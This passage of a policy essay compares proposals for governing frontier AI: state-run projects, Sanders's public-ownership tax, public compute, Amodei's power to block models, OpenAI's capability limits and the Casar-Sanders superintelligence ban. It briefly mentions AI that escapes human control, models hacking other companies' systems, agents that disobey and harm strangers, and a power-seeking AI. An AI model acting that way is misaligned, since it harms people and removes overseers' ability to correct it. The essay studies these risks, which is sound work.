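The obvious objection is that the government could guard a laboratory without running it. It could vet the staff, protect the buildings and share intelligence about spies, and leave the company to decide what to build. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that stopping well-resourced thieves may be impossible without government assistance, but that assistance need not include directing the company's work. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for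 AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, expects no company to adopt the strictest security alone, because it would lose staff and slow its research. The government would therefore have to require it of every competitor and help them all comply, which a regulator could do.

Aschenbrenner replies that regulation works over years, while he expects about a year in which the situation changes every week and somebody has to make life-or-death decisions on poor evidence. He concedes that regulation might be suitable if AI develops more slowly, so his argument for government command depends heavily on how fast AI improves near the end, which nobody knows. Someone who rejects the rest of the forecast could still accept his argument for government security, which does not depend heavily on that speed. He also says he is not confident that a government project would be competent.

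### Public ownership

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a newspaper article of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, which would make the state a part owner. He argues that AI grew out of the knowledge and creative work of tens of millions of people, who should share in the wealth and have a say in what happens next.

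Sanders took the idea from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who had published it in a tax journal the previous December, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms*. They left the rate to politicians, but wrote that it should be high enough to give the public an adequate voice in corporate decisions and to compensate injured workers and creators, and low enough to leave private investment mostly undisturbed. It is doubtful that a 50 percent rate would leave investment mostly undisturbed.

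Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. According to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, computing infrastructure, data centres or advanced robotics. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from the AI business within 90 days. Companies would pay the tax in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Its investors would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company.

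A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to approve them. No more than four members could belong to the same party, and one seat would go to an expert in AI safety. The commission would also put directors on each company's board. American Action Forum says the bill would require these directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests, and that shareholders could not hold them liable for doing so.

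With half the votes, a commission could block a decision but could not pass one alone, so the managers would formally still run the company. In practice, the other half would usually be split among many investors, and a commission that voted as a block would often get its way.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's size at current valuations. Each year the fund would pay out 5 percent of its value, or more than $1,000 for every American. Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the government. That is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But the payments would shrink as the companies lost value, and households that had come to rely on the money would lose income.

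The Trump administration's own talks were more about money than control. On 4 June, Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* relayed an account of preliminary discussions in which companies would voluntarily give up shares and the returns might go to American households. Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in 2025. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the equity into Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred something like a sovereign wealth fund. They had decided nothing, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had shown no enthusiasm.

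OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a stake by early July, but Anthropic and the White House had not discussed one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Some Republicans want a firmer legal basis for government stakes in companies of any kind. Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio has introduced a bill that would write the practice into the Defense Production Act and expand it, according to Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026), which is critical of the bill.

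*Why we need a TVA for AI*, by business professor Kim Sung-jae, describes proposals to separate profit from control. Non-voting shares would give the public part of the profits but no say in the company's decisions. A "golden share" would let the government veto decisions that threaten public safety without owning half the company. Sanders wants both the profits and the veto, and much of the trouble with his plan comes from combining them.

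#### Ackerman's call for confiscation

Ackerman went further than Sanders on 30 October, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He cited a researcher who still works at Anthropic despite putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Many people suspect that such predictions are meant to raise share prices. Ackerman answers that outsiders can't tell whether the owners are building something that could exterminate humanity or committing fraud, and that either would show they can't be trusted with AI.

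Some readers thought he wanted taxpayers to rescue the companies, partly because France had paid owners large sums when it nationalised firms in the 1980s. He corrected them three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), arguing that the owners should get nothing. He sees this as a question of sovereignty in which the people must prevail, and proposes using the Defense Production Act to achieve it.

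The act looks too weak for that, since a company that must put government orders first still belongs to its owners. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, read literally, the act would also let a president take over the distribution of computing power. This could in effect prevent anyone outside a government project from training a frontier model, though people dispute whether it would work without Congress or the courts. It would not transfer ownership either. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate people whose property it takes, and paying the companies' owners at market prices would cost trillions.

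Nationalisation would be much cheaper after a crash. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry when its bubble bursts, they should get ownership in return, which they mostly did not get in 2008. Other critics of the industry distrust any public investment in it. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* counts the administration's direct investments as part of a bailout that has already begun.

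#### Whether an owner would slow down

Sanders says that the American people must be able to slow AI down, but his fund would give them a financial reason not to. Its payments depend on the companies' market value, so if the commission delayed a model and investors cut that value by a fifth, every American would lose about $200 a year. A politician who wanted more cautious AI would have to defend that loss. Commission members who preferred growth could justify it by citing "financial solvency", one of the commission's official goals.

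Sanders's supporters have two replies. The first is that his bill tells the public's directors to put safety ahead of profit, which ordinary directors are not told to do. The second is that governments already want AI companies to grow, so public shares would strengthen an existing temptation. Belfield observes that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and that no US government would want to cause a crash. But public shares would strengthen the temptation a good deal, because most voters would notice a smaller cheque sooner than a lower index. A federal stake with no safety mandate would have the same drawback and nothing to offset it. Mint's *U.S. officials discuss taking financial stakes in AI industry* observed that such a stake would also give companies a stamp of approval from those who regulate their models.

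American Action Forum raises a concern about competition that points to another difficulty in the bill. The commission would have directors with the same goals in every large AI company, so rival companies might stop competing. The bill therefore forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct. But a company that slows down alone falls behind, so an effective slowdown would need coordination. If the courts treated a joint pause as competitive conduct, the commission could not bring about the slowdown that Sanders most wants from it.

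Vikram Khanna, a Singapore columnist, objects to the breadth of such plans in *Who should own AI?* (2026). He was answering the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who had compared AI to nuclear power because both can serve civilians or cause mass death. Khanna grants that the comparison partly holds for frontier models. He thinks it is much weaker for chips and data centres, and barely applies to the thousands of small companies that build applications. Sanders's tax would reach well beyond frontier developers. Sanders could fairly answer that he also wants to share the wealth, and that a data-centre owner's profits would serve that purpose as well as anyone else's. But then safety justifies only part of his bill.

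Critics also predict slower progress. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that the bill would deter innovation and hand China the lead. Sanders would probably see some of that slowdown as a success.

### Public computing and models beside private ones

A government could also build its own AI systems and leave the companies in private hands. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal proposed this at Vanderbilt University in September 2024, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. They were responding to the argument, which they attributed to Altman among others, that America needs its leading AI companies to stay ahead of China and so should not restrain them. They think it is itself dangerous for a country to depend on a few dominant companies for something its security requires.

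Under their plan, the government would build data centres, run its own cloud, organise public data and train models for national security and other public purposes. It would also regulate private AI companies somewhat as it regulates public utilities, with rules that keep markets competitive and stop powerful firms from abusing their position. Utility rules can, for example, require an electricity company to serve all its customers on fair terms.

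Sitaraman and Pascal particularly want the government to hire its own engineers. The federal government has contracted out its technical work for years, and they blame this for high fees, uneven quality and failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act's website. Engineers on the public payroll could build systems and tell officials whether a company's product was worth buying. The government already has a pilot program that connects researchers with computing power and data, but Sitaraman and Pascal find it too small and not truly public.

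A companion paper, *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024), examines building the public cloud under the same law that Ackerman would use to confiscate companies. This purpose suits the act better, since the government would be ordering equipment rather than taking over the supplier.

Kim finds a precedent in the Tennessee Valley. During the First World War, President Wilson began building a dam and factories there because the country needed a new source of material for explosives. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam, and promised a city with a million jobs. The public was enthusiastic, but Congress turned him down. The Tennessee Valley Authority later expanded public control over the region's electricity, and Kim credits its long-distance power lines and restrained prices with laying the foundation for growth. Congress only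 had to keep what the government had already built, whereas for AI it would first have to pay for the equivalent of the dam.

Critics usually object that a public system would be second-rate. Aschenbrenner dismisses a public cloud that offers "a few hundred million in compute for academics" as a category error. Belfield expects the computing for the largest training runs of 2030 to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Khanna doubts that bureaucracies are suited to the rapid trial and error behind most breakthroughs.

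The public system doesn't have to be the best in the world, so these points are not decisive. An agency with an adequate model of its own can keep working when a supplier withdraws, and having that alternative lets it negotiate better terms. An adequate model is probably enough for tax offices and veterans' hospitals, but it may not be for a military that expects its opponents to have the best models. The supplier would then keep its veto over military use, where it matters most.

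Public capacity does little to slow AI development, because a government laboratory is one more developer and the rules that Sitaraman and Pascal have in mind concern market structure. The two treat catastrophic danger from AI as remote but real, and conclude that the government should be at the forefront of safety research. Someone who thinks the danger is close will want the government to do more than research.

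### One project for the sake of safety

Other writers would put frontier development under one authority mainly to prevent accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should do this. She asks what a centralised project would need in order to be safe, and warns that a careless one could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. Drawing on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, she recommends seven features:

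- technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list;
- staff as well as leaders can trigger an emergency pause, and work goes on to the next stage only after someone has made a positive case that it is safe;
- a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or refuses major steps such as new training runs and wider permissions for a model;
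- internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, while a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe;
- a geopolitical unit follows rival countries and plans for emergencies, including stolen weights and a seizure of power from inside the project;
- another unit develops ways to check compliance with international limits on AI;
- the board decides how much of the project's research AI systems may do, and what authority they may have while they do it.

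Parts of this approach have precedents. In 2025, OpenAI's rules called for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model doubled, Anthropic's whenever it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's whenever it grew sixfold. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a version of the system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to warn the president of urgent threats. In its first year, the 1959 system cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

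Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to keep asking whether anyone can control systems more intelligent than people, and to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if it looks like no one can. Hers is the most direct response to disobedience among the proposals for state direction because it starts from the possibility that the system will not follow orders, while Sanders and Ackerman want to change who gives them.

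Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies such as Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, and the leading AI and chip companies. His model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which the United States led, Lockheed Martin was the main contractor and allies got access according to what they paid. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. The computing would be in the United States, under American security. Washington would consult its partners but make the final decisions, and the companies could still profit. The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow if that succeeded, and later absorb the remaining private and national projects.

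Belfield ranks private, national and allied AI projects on seven qualities. A private project comes last on legitimacy, security and safety. A national project is the most secure but comes last on avoiding rivalry, conflict and misuse, because other countries would fear it and a single government could turn it on its own citizens. An allied partnership comes first on everything except security, where it is second, and feasibility, where it is last. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

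He argues that the partnership would be safer because its members make nearly all advanced chips and employ much of the best talent, so together they would be far enough ahead to take their time. They would also have to share evidence about each training run, making it harder for one leader to take a reckless step in secret. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, hid much of its budget even from the vice president.

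Hayek's followers most value having several independent groups try different ideas, and centralisation gives that up. Hastings-Woodhouse would preserve some variety by giving each line of safety research its own team. That would help, but the teams would share a budget and leadership, and there would be no rival laboratory to expose the leaders' mistakes.

It is also uncertain whether anyone would use the power to stop the project. A government that starts a project to beat China has little reason to ask Congress for a board that can stop it. Belfield's partial answer is that allies and companies would not need a formal veto, because they could withdraw their chips, money and people if Washington ignored them. But he acknowledges that several of those allies depend on the United States for their defence, which weakens the threat. An American president who wanted to press ahead could probably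 keep most of them in the project.

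## Private development with a government power to block, and a ban

A government can have the power to stop an AI model without building, buying or ordering one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would leave frontier development to companies like his own but let officials block models they judge too dangerous. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want Congress to go further and ban the most powerful systems.

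### Amodei's proposals

Amodei used to ask governments for little more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day misbehave on its own or help someone make biological weapons, but did not know how to test for these dangers. He grants Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need. Anthropic therefore supported state laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and serious incidents, and expected lawmakers to learn from the evidence what to regulate.

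By June 2026 he thought the evidence had arrived, mainly because of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model could do to computer security. He now said that technical testers and auditors should examine frontier models, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has airliners examined, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fall short.

Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The rules would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's *Policy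 on the AI Exponential* called for authority "with teeth" but warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

Amodei went further on 30 November, in an essay that also announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) give the details:

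1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as at release. They would also report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model. Under a clear procedure, officials could block its release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
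3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside examiners would have roughly the access that employees have, on the model of bank supervision.
4. **A waiting period.** A developer with a much more capable new model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. **Thresholds.** Above certain levels of capability, officials could block a model's training or deployment unless its safeguards had improved to match.

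The biggest change since June is that officials could act before release, so the law would also cover internal deployment, the blind spot Nolan described.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it influenced the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself.

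Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks even the longer wait is too short. Common Dreams (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". He has a point, because a developer could spend the 90 days working with its previous model, which might be nearly as good. The agency's right to extend the wait may matter more than the wait's initial length, because repeated extensions would start to resemble a pause.

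Amodei gives no values for the thresholds. He would let a qualified agency set them, and suggests the federal testing centre whose independence WilmerHale expects Congress to examine. He prefers such thresholds to a cap on computing power.

The two rules also differ in who has the burden of proof. Under the testing rule, officials would apparently have to find an unacceptable risk before they could block a model. Under the threshold rule, the developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that judging models one at a time is bound to fail because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, officials applying the testing rule would pass many models they should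 have stopped, while the threshold rule would keep models off the market because developers couldn't show that their safeguards were good enough. Their argument is therefore much more damaging to the testing rule than to the threshold rule.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the requirements but doubts they would constrain companies much. The large laboratories already test their models, and he can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He says that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one as its real policy.

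### The European example

The European Union already has a power to block. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in Anthropic's framework.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in Europe or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. Before it does so, it may open a formal dialogue with the developer and make any resulting commitments binding. A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever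 is higher.

The European power is narrower than the one Amodei wants. A new airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, but a developer can sell a model in Europe without the Commission's approval. The act also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission therefore has considerable power over which models Europeans can buy, but little over what a Californian laboratory does with a model it doesn't release.

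The European law shows how blocking differs from state direction. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but it can't tell a company what to build instead, assign researchers to the work or claim the result for the government. An American agency under Amodei's plan would have the same limits. Several companies could still try different ideas, and officials would need to know only whether a model was safe enough.

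In practice, a power to block can also shape what developers build. An agency that refused every model without a certain kind of monitoring would in effect require that monitoring, just as the FAA's standards influence aircraft design. But a government that can only refuse still lacks much of what advocates of state direction want. Shareholders keep the profits, and a supplier can still veto the government's use of its model.

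### Altman and Brockman's limits

Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI published one by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles for standards that AI developers would share. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second would require a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

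The second principle is close to Amodei's, but the first goes further than any of his five. Altman and Brockman argue that people may be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned, meaning that it wants what its developers want. They would therefore limit capability even if alignment worked. The limit could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

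To measure capability they suggest perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the piece that actually came at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* pieces is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always assigned equal probability to ten possible continuations would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own figures over time.

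Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. A limit "relative to people" also requires measuring people on the same scale, and a person's skill at guessing the next word is a poor guide to their intelligence. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would look mainly at whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

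They say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't state a role for government in that decision. They also don't say who would check that laboratories respected the limits, or what would happen to one that didn't. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

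Companies could adopt shared standards without waiting for Congress and revise them as the measurements improved, and without a regulator, no official would gain the leverage over developers that Thierer fears. But Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep to comparable standards. A voluntary agreement would leave the same doubt about any laboratory that stayed out or cheated, so their complaint supports compulsory rules better than it supports OpenAI's own proposal. Amodei concludes that compliance must be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

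### The charge that rules protect incumbents

Many people in the industry suspect Amodei's motives. When he first asked for a government power to block, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made that accusation in November. As Freedom Bunker reports his argument, such rules are written for laboratories with many lawyers, and they let the established companies set the terms and then keep others out. In September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told the laboratories to police themselves without a cartel.

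Amodei's plan partly addresses this charge by applying the law only to frontier companies, so a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would have no obligations under it. Lawfare noted, in discussing an earlier essay of his, that start-ups dispute whether exemptions based on revenue spare them the burden. They could be right, because a company the law doesn't cover might still have to pay for audits to win customers who prefer officially approved models.

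At the frontier, the cost of paperwork is a weak objection, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford auditors, and computing power is a far larger obstacle for a newcomer. Other parts of the plan could affect competition more. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so an agency that relied on its power to reverse releases would have reason to be stricter with open models from the start. That could help companies that sell access to closed models, such as Anthropic.

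The effect of the waiting period depends on who has to wait. If every frontier developer had to wait after each big improvement, their order would probably stay much the same. If only a model that advanced the frontier triggered the wait, the rule would delay the leader while followers caught up. A dominant company would have little reason to want this second version, but it would help a company that expected to fall behind.

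Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, distrusts Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have supported was an industry draft in October. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block only models that posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and developers to remain liable for harm from their carelessness even if they follow the rules.

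Bullock concludes that Anthropic wants as little oversight as possible. His evidence weakens the charge that it wants strict rules to keep rivals out, since a company with that aim would be unlikely to lobby for weak ones. But Anthropic could still be acting out of self-interest, because a weak federal law that replaced stricter state laws would suit every established developer. Bullock suggests writing the bill that the November essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it. This is a fair test, and Amodei has said advocating for such a law will be one of his top priorities.

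Le Pogam makes a better objection when he points out that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Carr's threats to broadcasters show what an official can do with a licensing power. The clear procedure Amodei asks for would help if it limited the grounds for refusal and let a company appeal to a court. Congress would have to write those protections, and without them a president could punish a disfavoured laboratory by declaring its next model unsafe.

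### The Casar-Sanders ban

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It includes a permanent ban, a temporary pause, and a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' announcement, the ban would cover both AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains and AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI as well.

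The pause would begin immediately and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A company that broke the law would face dissolution, informally called the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

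The pause uses the same threshold as Anthropic's framework and the EU. In Europe, a model above it can stay on sale while its developer meets extra duties, but under the bill, development would stop until a new department had hired its staff and written its rules. A president who opposed the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who opposed the pause could just as easily shorten it by rushing out lenient rules.

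The permanent ban raises a different practical problem because a developer may not know until training is over whether it has built a superintelligence. The bill is meant to catch such systems earlier. Casar told reporters that it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Any model that can bluff in a card game has some capacity to deceive, so a strict reading could ban many ordinary models. The department would therefore need to set a sensible minimum.

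#### The supporters' reasons

Sen. Bernie Sanders's main argument is that the companies' own leaders admit they do not fully understand their technology and are losing control of it. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites recent cases in which models hacked into other companies' systems. It also quotes old promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. The sponsors made that charge in early September. It was weaker by December, after OpenAI had paused some training and Anthropic had delayed its next model.

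Casar says that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. He fears both superintelligence that acts alone and superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans." Better engineering would not address the second fear, so his case for a ban doesn't depend on the claim that nobody can control such a system.

Some employees of AI companies agree with the bill's sponsors. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objects to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, expects the current path to lead to an existential catastrophe. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously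 but asked for "a more measured approach".

The Los Angeles Times reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress and that Trump had resisted calls for more government oversight. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that the Democrats' victories have since made safety legislation more likely. Sanders would also have to reconcile the ban with his own plan for public ownership, because the ban would probably lower the value of the public's shares.

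#### Amodei's objection to a halt

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's point about authoritarian states is strong against a pause that binds only American companies. The bill would require the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. His own plan has a milder version of this problem, because its 90-day wait would not bind Chinese developers either. He answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills to track exported AI chips more closely, restrict China's purchases of chipmaking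 equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Sanders and Casar also want to use export controls, so they could give much of the same answer, but a lead of a few months would not last through a permanent ban.

AI's potential benefits are a better argument against the pause than against the ban. Casar says that the bill would not stop all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. Those breakthroughs may not require a system that outperforms people at almost everything. An indefinite pause above 10²⁵ operations would threaten more of those benefits, because it would also stop work on more capable models that fall well short of superintelligence.

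Amodei's confidence that companies can build powerful AI safely is the hardest of his reasons to assess. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how he would discover in time to stop that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined. If it would, Amodei's disagreement with the bill is mostly about China. If not, he needs to show that safeguards can keep up with the models, since someone who doubts that has good reason to want a ban that no safety case can lift.

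## Whether a system no one can control is useful to anyone

People on both sides of this debate agree that a system nobody can control is of little use to whoever has it. Defenders of private development see this as a reason to trust developers, who don't want to build something useless. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, wants regulators who can refuse permission. Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* quotes him as also saying that "nobody benefits from creating an AI system that's out of control." The two sides disagree about whether developers would discover the problem in time, and about who would bear the consequences if they didn't.

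### The argument step by step

The argument from usefulness runs as follows:

1. A tool is useful only if its holder can direct it.
2. Developers want to make useful tools, because customers buy them.
3. So developers will make their systems controllable, even if no law requires it.

The opening premise is true in extreme cases, since nobody wants a car that can't be steered, but a system can be useful without being fully controllable. Suppose an office gives an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, jobs that would each take $50 of an employee's time. The agent follows its instructions 99 times in 100. If the hundredth job costs the office $500 to put right, the office still gains $4,450 on every hundred jobs and will keep the agent. If the hundredth job instead does $10,000 of damage to a stranger's computers and nobody traces it to the office, the office gains $4,950 and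 has even less reason to stop using the agent.

Customers also tolerate some disobedience that developers build in on purpose. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, points out that ChatGPT refuses to help mix a poison, which is sensible but still not what its user asked for. Hundreds of millions of people use it anyway. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that imperfectly controlled agents are probably easier to build than perfectly controlled ones and may still look attractive to deploy, though it calls this plausible but not certain. The claim that they are easier to build seems safe, because perfect control is a stricter standard.

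It is mostly true that developers want to make useful tools, but the most profitable product may not be a tool. Aguirre argues that AI companies expect to earn far more by replacing workers than by helping them, since an employer that wouldn't pay thousands of dollars a year for productivity software will pay that much to replace an employee. A replacement is worth more if it needs less supervision. The employer still wants it to follow instructions, but an employer who has stopped supervising it will have trouble telling whether it does.

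An AI that obeyed its customers could still do harm. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2023) quotes Chiang, a science-fiction writer, who imagines an entirely obedient AI that keeps checking whether it has understood its instructions. He asks how anyone would prevent it from helping corporations make people's lives worse.

A developer can want a controllable system and wrongly believe it has built one, so the conclusion does not follow so easily. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) contains a formal model in which similar reasoning holds. An AI with a harmless goal, such as making paperclips, could switch on a second AI that accumulates power. The paperclip AI foresees that the second one would take all its resources and return none, so it leaves the second one off. People face the same problem when they decide whether to switch on the paperclip AI.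 But the model assumes that the paperclip AI is superintelligent and understands all the implications of what it might switch on, which is not true of human developers.

At least one developer doubts that ordinary incentives are enough. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in autumn 2026 that people might lose control of superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he thinks people could have more agency in the future, but probably only if the whole industry leaves its "default path".

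### Private gain and social loss

Even a developer who knows the exact odds may release a system it shouldn't. Suppose, for illustration, that a release brings a benefit of $10 billion with probability 0.99 and causes a loss of $2 trillion with probability 0.01. The developer keeps the whole benefit but bears only 1 percent of the loss, or $20 billion.

- The developer expects 0.99 × $10 billion − 0.01 × $20 billion = **$9.7 billion**.
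- Society expects 0.99 × $10 billion − 0.01 × $2,000 billion = **−$10.1 billion**.

The developer would expect to profit from the release until the chance of disaster reached one in three, but for society the release stops being worthwhile at about one in 200. The developer would decline at the original odds only if it had to pay for almost half the loss, about $990 billion, which few companies could do.

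A developer has a commercial reason to make its system controllable, but it will stop spending on control long before further work stops being worthwhile for everyone else. Using the same numbers, suppose $1 billion of extra safety work would halve the chance of disaster. Society would gain about $10 billion, mostly in avoided losses, but the developer would gain only $150 million, leaving it $850 million worse off.

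The example leaves out benefits that customers receive beyond what they pay. If the release were worth more than about $20.2 billion to society, it would be worthwhile despite the risk of disaster. A value that high is easy to imagine for a model that finds new medicines, so the example doesn't show that risky releases are usually bad for society. But a developer that considers only its own gains and losses would release the model whether or not the benefits to society were that large.

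Aguirre accepts that companies have strong reasons to reduce some risks. He thinks they have no natural market incentive to prevent other risks, such as mass surveillance, concentrated power and damage to political debate, because the harm falls on other people. He cites social media as a technology that already causes several of these harms and has gone mostly unregulated.

### When the argument works

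The argument from usefulness is sound where three conditions hold:

- people notice failures before they do serious harm;
- the cost of failures falls on the developer;
- engineers can repair what went wrong.

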